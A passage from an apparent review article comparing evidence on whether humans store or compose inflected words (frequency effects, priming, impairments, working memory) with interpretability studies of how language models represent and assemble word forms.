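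The evidence that people store regular forms above the threshold of six is better than the evidence that they don't store them below it. The figure of six came from a median split made after the data were collected. The third experiment was a planned test of the range below six. Its analysis by words found an effect of 8 milliseconds in the wrong direction, with a standard error of 23, so the usual margin of error still includes an effect as large as the 32 milliseconds in the second experiment. The contrast with the adjectives is more convincing, because it shows that the method can detect frequency effects among rare words. But Baayen and colleagues later reported surface frequency effects even for rare regular verbs, as Fruchter, Stockall and Marantz (2013) point out in *MEG masked priming evidence for form-based decomposition of irregular verbs*. The experiments do count against the strong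 version of the words and rules theory, under which surface frequency should never matter for regular forms.

Even if the effect is absent for rare words, people may still store them whole. Ullman, Bulut and Walenski (2024) make this point in *Hijacking limitations of working memory load to test for composition in language*, although they believe that people compose most regular forms. On Bybee's account, people who store "jumps" but rarely meet it will recognise it mainly through its links to "jump" and "jumped", so its own frequency will hardly matter.

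Bybee's account also predicts that surface frequency matters more for nouns than for verbs, because a regular noun has only two common forms, while a regular verb has four and so gets more support from related forms. Alegre and Gordon found no such difference, but they had not designed their experiments to test for it. They also note that the rival accounts avoided the same problem only because they were too vague to make such a prediction.

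The task also affects the result. In 1990, Sandeep Prasada, Pinker and William Snyder showed people a verb's stem and asked them to say its past tense. People said "jumped" no faster than "boiled", although "jumped" is much more common and the verbs themselves are equally frequent. They did say common irregular past tenses faster than rare ones. Alegre and Gordon point out that the participants had just read the stem, so adding -ed was an easy way to answer even if they also had "jumped" in memory. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that people compose regular forms and store irregular ones.

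### Base frequency

*Recognition of affixed words and the word frequency effect* (Taft, 1979), an earlier lexical decision study, held surface frequency constant and varied base frequency. "Sized" and "raked" each occurred four times in a count of about a million words, but all the forms of "size" together occurred 154 times and all the forms of "rake" only 15 times. Across twenty such pairs, the 25 participants took an average of 558 milliseconds to respond to the words with common stems and 607 milliseconds for the others. If people recognised "sized" purely as a whole, the frequency of "size" should not have helped them.

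In another experiment, Taft held base frequency constant and found that surface frequency also matters. People took 526 milliseconds for common forms like "things" and 561 for rarer ones like "worlds". Taft explained both results by comparing the mind to a library. A reader removes the ending from "likes" and looks up "like" in a catalogue of stems, which is quicker for common stems. The catalogue leads to a fuller record, where the reader checks that "like" and "-s" go together. This check is quicker for common combinations. So a surface frequency effect does not rule out decomposition, because people may know how often two parts combine.

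Alegre and Gordon object that nine of the twenty rarer forms in Taft's surface frequency experiment came from verbs made out of nouns, such as "classed" and "numbered". If people store the verb "to number" separately from the noun, then the noun's occurrences should not count towards the base frequency of "numbered". Still, their own results agree with Taft's about stems. Among words with similar surface frequencies, average response times rose from about 560 to 600 to 625 milliseconds as base frequencies fell from around 100 to 50 to 25.

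Other researchers did not always find a base frequency effect, which seemed to show that people sometimes skip the stem. In 2004 Taft replied that decomposition could be compulsory and still leave no visible effect. As Fruchter and colleagues summarise the argument, a common stem is easier to find, but when two words have the same surface frequency, the one with the more common stem is harder to put back together. For example, "sized" makes up only 4 of the 154 occurrences of "size" and its forms, or about 3%, whereas "raked" makes up 27% of the occurrences of "rake" and its forms. A reader who has found "size" has little reason to expect -ed, so the time saved in finding the stem may be lost in combining it with the ending.

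Taft's version makes a further prediction, which matters because an account that can explain both the presence and the absence of an effect risks explaining anything. If the task depends mainly on whether the stem and the ending go together, people should be slower with common stems. Taft reported this reversal in 2004, and it is hard to explain if people simply switch between parts and wholes.

The presence of a base frequency effect is also ambiguous. The frequency of a stem can affect recognition either because people look up the stem or because they have stored many related words. In Bybee's account, "sized" gets support from its links to "size", so a frequent relative should help even though people don't strip off the ending.

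### Masked priming

If readers take words apart, they might do so before they know which word they are reading. To test this, experimenters flash one word, the prime, for less than a twentieth of a second and then show a second word for a lexical decision. Participants usually don't notice the prime, but it can still speed up their response.

Seeing "teacher" speeds up recognition of "teach". "Corner" also speeds up "corn", although the two words are unrelated in meaning. "Brothel" does not speed up "broth", even though it contains all its letters, because -el, unlike -er, is not an English ending. Fruchter and colleagues cite a review of nineteen studies with similar findings. Readers apparently split off anything that looks like an ending before they have identified the word.

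This is good evidence that readers decompose words early, but not that the decomposition follows grammar. Readers split "teacher" into "teach" and "-er", as a linguist would, but they also wrongly split "corner" into "corn" and "-er". An experimenter who had tested only words like "teacher" could easily have concluded that readers were detecting the grammatical ending, when the spelling was enough.

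Davide Crepaldi and colleagues found that "fell" sped up recognition of "fall", but pairs with the same spelling pattern, such as "bell" and "ball", showed no such effect, so spelling alone does not explain the results for irregular verbs. They inferred that "fell" and "fall" share an entry at a later stage, where the mind groups all the forms of a word together. That would explain the priming without a rule that breaks "fell" into parts.

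Fruchter and colleagues thought this conclusion premature, because some of the comparison pairs matched the irregular verbs in spelling but not in sound. "Drought" and "drink", for example, had served as the comparison for "thought" and "think". Fruchter and colleagues matched both spelling and sound, and recorded magnetic activity in the brains of 16 people who saw each prime for 33 milliseconds. Irregular primes affected a response on the underside of the left hemisphere that peaks roughly 170 milliseconds after a word appears. Earlier studies had linked this response to splitting words like "teacher" into parts. The priming also depended on how well other verbs support the irregular pattern. For instance, "lend" and "lent" support "send" and "sent", but no other verbs support "fly" and "flew".

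Fruchter and colleagues conclude that readers break "left" into "lef" and "-t" and recognise "lef" as a version of "leave". The early timing is hard to explain under the words-and-rules account, which connects "left" to "leave" only through a link between stored words. It doesn't rule out a single network, which could also learn that similar spellings tend to go with similar stems. Fruchter and colleagues did not test that possibility because they expected the predictions to depend heavily on the network's details.

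When the prime is visible for longer, regular past tenses often help people recognize their stems more than irregular ones do. This difference may come from overlap in spelling and sound, since "walked" contains its whole stem, unlike "sang". Some researchers have instead taken it as evidence that people compose only regular forms.

### Invented verbs and the German plural

Nobody can have stored the past tense of a verb an experimenter has just made up. If speakers have a rule that applies to any verb, they should be as willing to add -ed to "ploamph", which sounds like nothing in English, as to "plip", which sounds like "flip" and "clip". In a 1993 study, Prasada and Pinker asked people to produce and rate past tenses of such verbs. People produced irregular past tenses more often, and rated them higher, when the invented verb resembled real irregular verbs. Regular past tenses at first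 seemed to benefit from similarity too, but Prasada and Pinker argued that people disliked "ploamphed" only because they disliked "ploamph". The effect disappeared once the researchers subtracted the ratings of the stems.

McClelland and Patterson reply that the subtraction may have removed a real effect, because a strange-sounding stem almost by definition resembles few known verbs. They prefer an experiment by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, who used only invented verbs that sound like possible English words. Some of these verbs ended in sounds that reliably go with one kind of past tense. For example, more than 300 English verbs in their collection end in a sound like the last one in "rush" or "laugh", and all of them are regular. People rated the regular past tenses of invented verbs with such endings higher, even after Albright and Hayes allowed for competition from irregular patterns.

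This result is hard to reconcile with a single rule that ignores how verbs sound. But Albright and Hayes explain it with a model made of many rules, so it is not evidence against rules in general. Each rule applies to a particular group of sounds and has a score for how reliably it works. People who used such rules would compose "rushed" and still be influenced by similar verbs.

Meaning can also affect which past tense people choose. Michael Ramscar gave people the invented verb "frink" in different stories. People tended to say "frank" when the story suggested a meaning like "drink", and were more likely to say "frinked" when it suggested something like "blink". A rule that depends only on whether a word is a verb should not produce this difference, though a speaker with two systems might use meaning to search memory before falling back on the rule.

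These tests are hard to interpret in English because adding -ed is both the proposed rule and by far the most common pattern, applying to 86% of the thousand most common verbs. A network that had only learned the most common pattern would extend it too. Gary Marcus and colleagues therefore turned to German, where only a small minority of nouns form their plural with -s. They argued that -s is still the default, which speakers use whenever they can't rely on memory, and listed 21 situations where this should happen, including names and foreign words.

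McClelland and Patterson point out that German speakers don't treat these situations alike. Even in the original experiment, names and foreign words gave different results, although speakers should have had only the default to use for both. Ulrike Hahn and Ramin Nakisa later tested several of the situations and found that surnames were the only case in which speakers nearly always used -s. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken". This counts against a single default that applies whenever memory fails. Still, the surnames show that speakers can extend a rare ending very consistently, so the number of words that take an ending can't be the only thing that determines how readily speakers extend it. A network would have to learn that surnames in particular go with -s.

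Researchers have also disagreed about how suddenly the rule appears in children's speech. Pinker describes the discovery of the -ed rule as an epiphany, and Marcus and colleagues pointed to a boy called Adam, whose use of the regular past tense rose from 0 to 100% within three months. The 100% figure was based on eight observations. James Hoeffner noted that the same records could equally be described as a gradual rise from 24% to 44% over six months. Across three children, reliable use of -ed took about a year to develop. This fits a network that learns gradually, but children could also learn a rule early and often fail to apply it at first.

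### Selective impairment

Some patients with damage towards the front of the left side of the brain have particular trouble with regular verbs. Ullman and colleagues described one who gave the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of invented ones. Patients who have lost knowledge of word meanings often do worse with irregular verbs instead. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, meaning that each ability can fail while the other is relatively spared. They have often taken such patterns as evidence for separate mental systems, in this case one for rules and one for words.

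But regular and irregular past tenses also differ in how hard they are to pronounce. In Ullman's study, regular past tenses ended in 2.0 consonants on average and irregular ones in 1.2. This difference is typical of English, since -ed often adds a consonant to the stem, as in "helped", while irregular verbs usually change a vowel. McClelland and Patterson, working with Helen Bird and others, found ten patients who did better with irregular verbs on an ordinary list. They gave these patients a second list in which the two kinds of verb were similarly complex in sound.

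| Task | Ordinary list: irregular | Ordinary list: regular | Matched list: irregular | Matched list: regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the past tense | 37% | 20% | 26% | 29% |
| Repeating a word | 68% | 47% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading a word aloud | 44% | 24% | 41% | 27% |

The difference disappeared in the first two tasks but remained in reading. McClelland and Patterson attribute the remaining difference to irregular forms such as "rose" and "ground", which are also nouns for concrete things. This is plausible, but the matched list did not test it. The repetition results are the most informative. On the ordinary list, patients had more trouble with regular forms even when they only had to repeat them, so at least part of their difficulty was with producing the sounds.

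Brain scans have not settled whether people store or compose inflected words. In one study, regular verbs produced more activity than irregular ones in Broca's area, which researchers often associate with grammar. In another, both activated it equally. In *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, Westermann and Jones (2021) suspect that the studies disagree because their verbs differed in frequency, length and similarity to other verbs. They asked whether such differences could produce a double dissociation in a network with no separate systems for rules and words.

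Westermann and Jones's network turns the sounds of a verb's stem into the sounds of its past tense. At first, almost all of its connections run directly from input to output. When it stops improving, it adds hidden units that respond to particular groups of similar-sounding verbs, which creates a second, indirect pathway. Westermann and Jones trained five such networks on 1,271 verbs, 111 of them irregular. All five learned every verb and ended up with about 361 hidden units on average. Neither the input nor the design of the network marked verbs as regular or irregular.

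The pathways nonetheless came to differ. In the network that Westermann and Jones analysed in detail, regular verbs produced slightly more activity than irregular ones in the direct pathway (averages of 864 and 844) and far less in the indirect pathway (21.4 and 75.5). Every verb used both pathways, but a verb depended more on the indirect one if it was frequent or if similar-sounding verbs had different past tenses, as "sing" and "bring" do. Common regular verbs such as "ask" also used it heavily. Someone who scanned this network as if it were a brain would find a double dissociation, and might wrongly infer that one pathway contained the rule and the other a memory for exceptions.

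The direct pathway was more active for regular verbs because of their sounds. When Westermann and Jones used 76 verbs matched for complexity of sound, irregular verbs produced more activity in both pathways (853 against 799 in the direct pathway), so there was no longer a double dissociation.

The network shows that a double dissociation can arise without separate systems for rules and words, so finding one in people does not establish that they have separate systems. Nor does the result establish that people work like the network. A defender of words and rules could also object that the indirect pathway, whose units each respond to between one and 136 verbs, is a kind of word memory. Defenders made this objection to an earlier network that had one unit for every verb. The network also uses the indirect pathway heavily for common regular verbs, which fits the weak version of their account,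 on which people store such verbs.

Comparisons between groups of words inside a language model have the same confound. A unit that is active on "helped" and "asked" but not "dug" could be responding to regular inflection, the letters "ed" or the cluster of consonants at the end of the word.

### Working memory

Ullman and colleagues designed a test that they hoped would detect composition more directly. People can hold only a few items in mind at once. If they hold "walked" as two items, "walk" and "-ed", and "dug" as one, they should find several regular past tenses harder to remember than several irregular ones.

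The 46 participants, all native speakers of English, saw one word at a time and had to say the third most recent word. After "walked", "died" and "snoozes", for example, the correct response was "walked". Each person saw 64 regular and 64 irregular past tenses in separate lists, with the same other words, such as "grieving", mixed into both. All the past tenses had one syllable, and Ullman and colleagues paired regular and irregular forms with similar sounds and frequencies, such as "stepped" and "swept".

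People got 64% of the regular past tenses right and 72% of the irregular ones. They got 62% of the other words right in the regular lists and 65% in the irregular lists, although these words were the same in both. In a separate test with stems such as "walk" and "dig", they got 90% of the regular verbs right and 87% of the irregular ones. So the disadvantage for regular verbs depended on the past tense, not on the verbs.

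The errors show where the difference came from:

| Type of error | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Stem alone ("walk", "dig") | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| Stem with another ending ("walking", "digs") | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Past tense with an extra ending ("dugs") | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Anything else | 24.8% | 26.8% |

Errors that kept the stem but lost the past tense account for the whole gap, and without them people would have done slightly better on regular verbs than on irregular ones. One would expect this if people store "walk" and "-ed" separately and sometimes drop or swap the ending. But people might instead store "walked" and "kicking" whole and blend them into "walking". Ullman and colleagues reply that blending doesn't easily explain why people said things like "dugs" but never "walkeds". That evidence is thin, since errors like "dugs" made up only 0.6% of responses to irregular verbs.

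Matching the words was difficult here too. Ullman and colleagues chose the pairs carefully, but regular and irregular forms still differed on eight of the thirteen properties they measured. Regular forms had more sounds, for instance, and their spellings resembled those of different words. The effect appeared both with and without statistical adjustments for these properties. A remaining worry is that the other words in the lists may have been easier to confuse with "walked" than with "dug", since most were bare stems or regular forms with -s or -ing.

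Ullman and colleagues also looked for regular forms that people might store. Some regular verbs rhyme with irregular ones, as "glide" rhymes with "ride", and on their account people store "glided" to avoid saying "glode". The 25 regular verbs in the experiment that rhymed with an irregular verb had almost no disadvantage, with 69% correct against 71% for their irregular partners. For the other 39, the figures were 61% and 72%. Men did worse on regular forms than on irregular ones, whether the regular forms were common or rare, whereas women did reliably worse only on the rare ones. Ullman and colleagues had predicted this from earlier work suggesting that women store more common regular forms. But the comparison used only 13 common and 13 rare regular verbs, and the statistical support was weak. They describe these analyses as exploratory and call for replication.

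The findings gave little support to the view that people compose every inflected form. If "felt" is "feel" plus -t, it should be as hard to hold in mind as "walked", while "dug", with its silent ending, might be easier. But Ullman and colleagues found no reliable difference between irregular verbs with an audible ending and other irregular verbs. This is hard to reconcile with the priming results, unless readers split "felt" into parts when they see it and then remember it as a whole. Ullman and colleagues do not claim that the other accounts cannot explain their findings.

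### What the accounts share and where they differ

Fifty years of experiments have brought the accounts closer together. Their defenders can now accept that experience with a particular regular form affects how people process it later, though they explain the effect differently. On the words-and-rules account, people may have stored the form, while on the network account its connections have become stronger. For Taft, people have learned how often the stem and the ending combine. People can also still compose a form they have stored. Someone who has "walked" in memory can add -ed to an invented verb, and may well either retrieve or compose "walked", depending on the task.

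The claim that regular inflection depends only on the category "verb" has also become harder to defend. Many specific rules or a network can explain Albright and Hayes's results, but one uniform rule alone cannot. McClelland and Patterson concede that a rule-based model could become empirically indistinguishable from a network if its rules varied in strength, developed gradually and took account of sound and meaning. One might then regard the rules as a higher-level description of the network.

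Irregular verbs are still in dispute. McClelland and Patterson count 181 and find that 177 keep something of the regular pattern. "Kept", "said" and "built" end in "t" or "d", as regular past tenses do, and "sang" keeps the consonants of "sing". A single network can use the same connections for the shared part, and in an account with rules for every verb, "kept" can be "keep" plus an ending. Under the words-and-rules theory, the resemblance can only be something stored in memory. But neither rival theory readily explains why people in the working-memory experiment turned "walked" into "walk" so often and "dug" into "dig" so rarely.

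Researchers still disagree most about whether people have one mechanism or two. None of the measures discussed here can settle this alone, because each account can accommodate frequency effects, priming and selective impairment. The most informative experiments separated properties that normally occur together. For example, "corner" has the spelling of the ending "-er" but not the ending itself, and the matched lists for patients separated regularity from complexity of sound.

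## How language models store and assemble word forms

An English speaker can see the word "go" in "goes", but a language model usually receives such common forms as single tokens with unrelated numbers, which don't show the shared spelling. In Pythia's vocabulary, "go" is number 564 and "goes" is 4,566, while "grab" and "grabs" are 10,013 and 42,562. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare learning such pairs to the way English speakers memorise irregular ones like "is" and "are".

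Among rarer verbs, "uphold" is one Pythia token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds", so the two forms share no token. Capital letters cause a similar problem, since "say" is one token and "SAY" is two, "SA" and "Y". The vocabulary also contains "s" on its own, but the model rarely produces it as an ending for common verbs.

The question that psychologists ask about people therefore needs restating for language models. In one sense a model certainly stores "goes", because each token has its own embedding, the list of numbers that the model looks up for it. We don't know in advance whether that embedding is systematically related to the one for "go". For "upholds", the model has to combine two tokens, and it might build the result from a stem and an ending or retrieve a stored entry for the whole word.

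### Separate entries that follow a pattern

Many of the separate entries turn out to be related. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, show that adding a fixed list of numbers, or offset, to the embedding of a base form often gives a good approximation of an inflected form. The same offset works for many words. For "walked", we can write this as

$$v_{\text{walked}} = v_{\text{walk}} + o_{\text{past}} + r_{\text{walked}}$$

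where $v$ is an embedding, $o_{\text{past}}$ is the offset that all past tenses share, and $r_{\text{walked}}$ is whatever remains. If the remainder is close to zero, the entry for "walked" contains almost nothing that the model couldn't compute from "walk" and the offset.

Reif and colleagues also built models that compose such forms from a base and an offset. These models did about as well as the unmodified Llama-3-8B on a range of English tasks, so the remainders probably matter little for the composed forms. But the offsets are less consistent in models with larger vocabularies, which Reif and colleagues describe as representing inflections as individual lexical units.

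Models may also use offsets as they compute an answer. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave models of very different sizes tasks such as turning a verb into its past tense. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, performed a key part of the computation by simple addition. An addition that works for many verbs resembles a past-tense rule, but the mechanism appeared only in tasks that relied on what the model had learned in training, not in tasks where it could find the answer in the prompt.

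### Words that arrive in pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed that models have an "inner lexicon", a store of whole words, including many that the tokenizer splits. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They split familiar words at random, turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the activation at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the closest embedding belonged to the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced a typing error instead, the figure was about 40%.

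Words that have no token of their own have no embedding to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the activation at the last piece of each word into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated up to 64% of the words when the activation came from layers 5 to 7, and 77% when a success from any layer counted. The researchers suggest that the other 23% may be missing from the inner lexicon. The model may instead represent these words in a form that this prompt can't bring out.

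The rebuilding seems to have two stages. In the first few layers, attention heads copy information from the earlier pieces of a word to the last one. Feed-forward layers then add a vector that resembles the whole word. To test the second stage, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed these additions. The proportion of words they could recover from the activations fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen additions had little or no effect.

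This looks like storage, since the model received the stem and the ending separately and still produced a vector for the whole word. But the result is partly built into the test, because removing the additions that resemble "eating" is bound to make the activation less like "eating". A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the model's answers. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two, the model still named the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random additions and to 41% when they removed the ones that resembled the country's name. So the model uses the whole-word vectors, at least for names, which have no inflection.

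A model that assembles words from their parts could pass the same tests. If the embedding of "eating" is close to that of "eat" plus an offset, a feed-forward layer might produce it by adding the offset. Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft" because a word's representation combines several vectors and the model may retrieve it in more than one layer.

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) looked for composition more directly in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They collected 3,432 English words that each of six models can read as either one token or two, such as "limit" or "li" plus "mit". They ran each word and its pieces through the model separately and added the activations of the pieces. They then fitted a rotation on 2,745 of the words, applied the same rotation to the sums for the other 687, and checked whether each rotated sum identified the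 right word.

In all six models, adding the pieces worked better than multiplying or subtracting them. Addition worked well in both early and late layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it worked well in early layers but less well in later ones. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it worked only moderately well, and only at the embeddings. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of non-linear composition or memorisation.

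The results for Gemma and Aya look like composition, and words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", matched better than simple words like "progress". But about two thirds of the words were simple, with pieces like "li" and "mit" that mean nothing by themselves, so some of the match may come from shared spelling. The researchers also added the activations together themselves, so the results show that whole words and their pieces have related representations, but not that the model adds them.

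When Peng and colleagues fed both pieces to the model together, the Llama models also matched well in their middle layers. Kaplan and colleagues' account would explain this without the model adding the pieces together. By those layers, the activation at the second piece may already contain the retrieved word, and a sum that includes this activation would match however the model arrived at the word. The Llama result is therefore compatible with both storage and composition.

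Splitting words into single letters is a more extreme test. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models exam-style questions one character at a time. They counted an ordinary token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches to the activation at any character. These are the results for ARC-Easy, a set of science questions:

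| Model | Accuracy with ordinary tokens | Accuracy with single characters | Tokens recovered in the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

Yang and colleagues then removed each word's direction from the activations at its characters. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in an early layer but hardly changed when they started in a late one. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the first five layers also reduced recovery. This is good evidence that the models combine characters into words and then use those words. How much a model recovers is a poor guide to how much accuracy it keeps, since Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen but lost far more accuracy. This may be partly because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers.

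Yang and colleagues' experiment shows both assembly and storage, because the model assembles characters into an entry it already had. Since "walked" can be a token, recovering it doesn't show whether the model used "walk" and "-ed" as intermediate steps.

### Word identity and inflection across layers

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) examined what language models do with a word after the middle layers, if they have rebuilt it by then. The study used 25 models and covered English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict each word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme from the activation at that word. A lexeme is the word regardless of inflection, so "walk" and "walked" share one. For each prediction they used a linear probe and a non-linear one with 64 hidden units. When a word was split into pieces,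 they used the activation at the last piece.

In English, linear probes predicted inflection with 90% to 98% accuracy at almost every layer. Accuracy for lexemes usually started at 80% or more and fell in later layers. Taken at face value, this means that models keep information about a word's grammar but gradually lose information about which word it was.

Li and Subramani complicate this picture with a control in which they gave every distinct word form a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising individual forms. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random labels. The random-label figures below, for linear probes on Pythia-6.9B, are the reported accuracy minus the reported selectivity.

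| Depth in the model | Inflection | Random labels | Lexeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 94.2% | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| One quarter | 98.2% | 63.5% | 92.8% |
| Half | 97.4% | 55.8% | 86.5% |
| Three quarters | 96.6% | 50.9% | 82.9% |
| Last layer | 95.3% | 46.9% | 77.2% |

At the embedding, the probe predicted random labels almost as well as it predicted inflection. It must have seen most of the test words during training, and each one-token word has the same embedding in every sentence. The 94.2% therefore shows little more than that a probe can memorise which forms are plural and which are past. In later layers, accuracy on inflection hardly changes, but random labels become much harder to predict because individual forms are harder to recognise. The resulting rise in selectivity is better evidence that words with the same inflection have something in common in those layers.

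Pythia's training history supports this reading. Probes predicted inflection accurately even at the earliest checkpoint, after one training step, when the model could hardly have learned any grammar. Selectivity rose over the next few checkpoints. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model had encoded inflection from the start.

The lexeme results need the same caution. Selectivity for lexemes was low everywhere, reaching only 0.14 in Pythia-6.9B, so the probes mostly recognised "walked" as a particular form and gained little from its relation to "walk". Li and Subramani also conclude that models encode lexemes increasingly non-linearly in deeper layers, but the evidence is mixed. The non-linear probe was more accurate than the linear one in the last layer of BERT-Base, an older model (62.9% against 50.7%), but less accurate in the last layer of Llama-3-8B (56.8% against 74.9%), perhaps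 because 64 hidden units are too few to distinguish so many lexemes. Where non-linear probes were more accurate, they were usually less selective, which suggests they memorised more. For inflection, the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy, and the linear ones were generally more selective.

Turkish, in which a stem can take many endings, had the largest fall in lexeme accuracy, from about 95% to 25%. Its inflection accuracy, around 80% to 90%, was also slightly lower than the other languages'. Li and Subramani attribute this to its many rare forms, since probes did worse on rare words and rare inflections in general.

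Li and Subramani found that a linear probe could identify only 31.5% of Russian lexemes at the embedding in Qwen2.5-7B, but 96.0% a quarter of the way through the model. The likely explanation is that the tokenizer splits many Russian words, and the last piece, often just an ending, doesn't identify the word until attention heads have brought in the rest. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' account of how models rebuild words, which was based on a different method.

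Li and Subramani also shifted activations from one inflection towards another, for example from "-ed" to "-ing", and nearly always changed the probe's prediction. They did not measure the effect on the model's own output.

### Two routes for copying

A model that copies a word from earlier in a text could copy it token by token or as a unit. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that do each. Their example is "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They gave models a sequence of random tokens followed by such a word, and then repeated the random tokens. They identified "concept" heads as those whose output just before the second "w" raised the probability of "ax" as the token after it. A head that copies one token at a time would affect only "w". To find "token" heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured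 the effect on the next token. Token heads tend to take information from the next token to be copied, and concept heads from the end of the word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token heads prevented the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the concept heads made it worse at translating and giving synonyms but left exact copying intact. The model could copy ordinary English words with either kind disabled. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied, writing "my comments on his lines" instead of "my comments to his lines".

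The concept heads carry meaning across languages. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese.

The researchers compare the two kinds of head to dual-route accounts of human reading, in which people can either turn letters into sounds or recognise a word as a whole. After a brain injury, one patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The model that paraphrased likewise kept the meaning but lost the exact words. In both cases, damage to one route left the other working. The evidence for separate routes is in one respect better for the model, because the researchers chose which parts to disable and could test the same model before and after.

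Still, the routes are not fully separate. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7B also takes information from the ends of words, and some concept heads in OLMo-2-7B copied single tokens earlier in training. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

The comparison with reading also doesn't extend to the words-and-rules account of inflection. The token route copies tokens as they are, so if "walked" is one token, it copies "walked" whole. It has no rule for adding -ed, and the model can copy a word by either route without composing anything.

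The two kinds of head can still help locate inflection. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of 80 heads of each kind to filter the activations of Llama-2-7B. They tested whether, for example, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" came closest to "dancing". The concept filter raised accuracy from 47% to 80% on analogies about meaning, such as countries and their capitals. The token filter worked best for changes of ending like "code" to "coding". Plural nouns such as "cows" worked with either filter, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the token filter. The researchers suggest this is because the -s on a verb has more to do with agreement than with meaning, whereas "cows" differs from "cow" in both meaning and spelling.

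### What "stored" and "composed" can mean for a network

In Evans's example, a speaker has either 100 separate states or 20 shared ones. A model's embeddings are easy to count in the same way because each token has its own, and someone could delete the entry for "walked" without changing the one for "walk". States are harder to count in the rest of the network, because the same feed-forward weights process every word. The vector these weights add for "eating" may be a sum of parts they also use for "eats" and "running".

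Whether a form has its own entry is therefore a separate question from whether that entry's contents follow from a stem and an ending. A single-token "walked" is stored because it has its own entry, but where the offsets are consistent, it is also composed, since the stem and ending largely predict what the entry contains. The size of the remainder $r_{\text{walked}}$ measures how far the entry differs from that prediction, and it can vary across words and models.

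The feed-forward layers have no entries to count, so storage and composition have to be defined there by the effects of changes. A form is stored to the extent that a researcher can alter it without affecting related forms, and composed to the extent that altering its stem or ending alters the form too. A form can be partly stored and partly composed. Davies's revision test would also apply here. If someone edited a model's weights so that it treated "eat" as meaning "drink", the meaning of "eating" would change only if the model composed it from "eat".

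Kaplan and colleagues removed what the feed-forward layers added for "eating" but left the weights that produced it in place. If disabling those weights made the model fail on both "eating" and "eats", the weights would belong to the stem. If the model failed on "eating" and "running" but not "eats", they would belong to the ending. If it failed only on "eating", the model would have something close to an entry for that one word.

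## Whether a model's category extends to new words

A grammatical pattern is productive if speakers extend it to words they have never encountered in that pattern. In 1958, Jean Berko showed children a creature called a "wug", and the children called two of them "wugs". Wilson and Frank (2026) define productivity more broadly in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, as the ability to produce and understand expressions one has not produced or understood before.

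Success on known words can't show that a model extends a category to new ones. A large model's training data contains almost every common noun with its verbs, so "the tables are" could come from a memorised list or from a category. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses invented words, or nonce words, in all its experiments to rule out memorisation.

A model can handle a new word by analogy with a similar known one. Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, asked six models and 160 people for the plurals of invented nouns in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. One older model, BERT, failed in every language. The other five did about as well as people overall and better than people in English. But the researchers made each noun by changing the first consonant of a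 real one, as in "rospital", so a model could get "rospitals" from "hospitals" without any general category of nouns. Both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", presumably because of "fungi".

### "A" and "an"

English speakers use "a" before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds. The first letter usually shows which to use, but "hour" begins with a vowel sound and "university" with a consonant sound. Language models receive tokens that show neither letters nor sounds. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) investigated how three small models still choose the right article.

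Kim and Lee searched Wikipedia for tokens that occurred at least 30 times after "a" or "an" and followed the same one of those two words at least 95% of the time. They labelled the tokens that followed "an" as beginning with a vowel sound. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of tokens such as "apple" and "banana", whose first letter agrees with this label, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". A classifier that had learned only about letters would get every exception wrong.

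| Model | Ordinary tokens | Accuracy on held-out ordinary tokens | Exceptions classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8,934 | 99.89% | 41 of 41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8,915 | 99.85% | 39 of 41 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9,873 | 99.93% | 49 of 50 |

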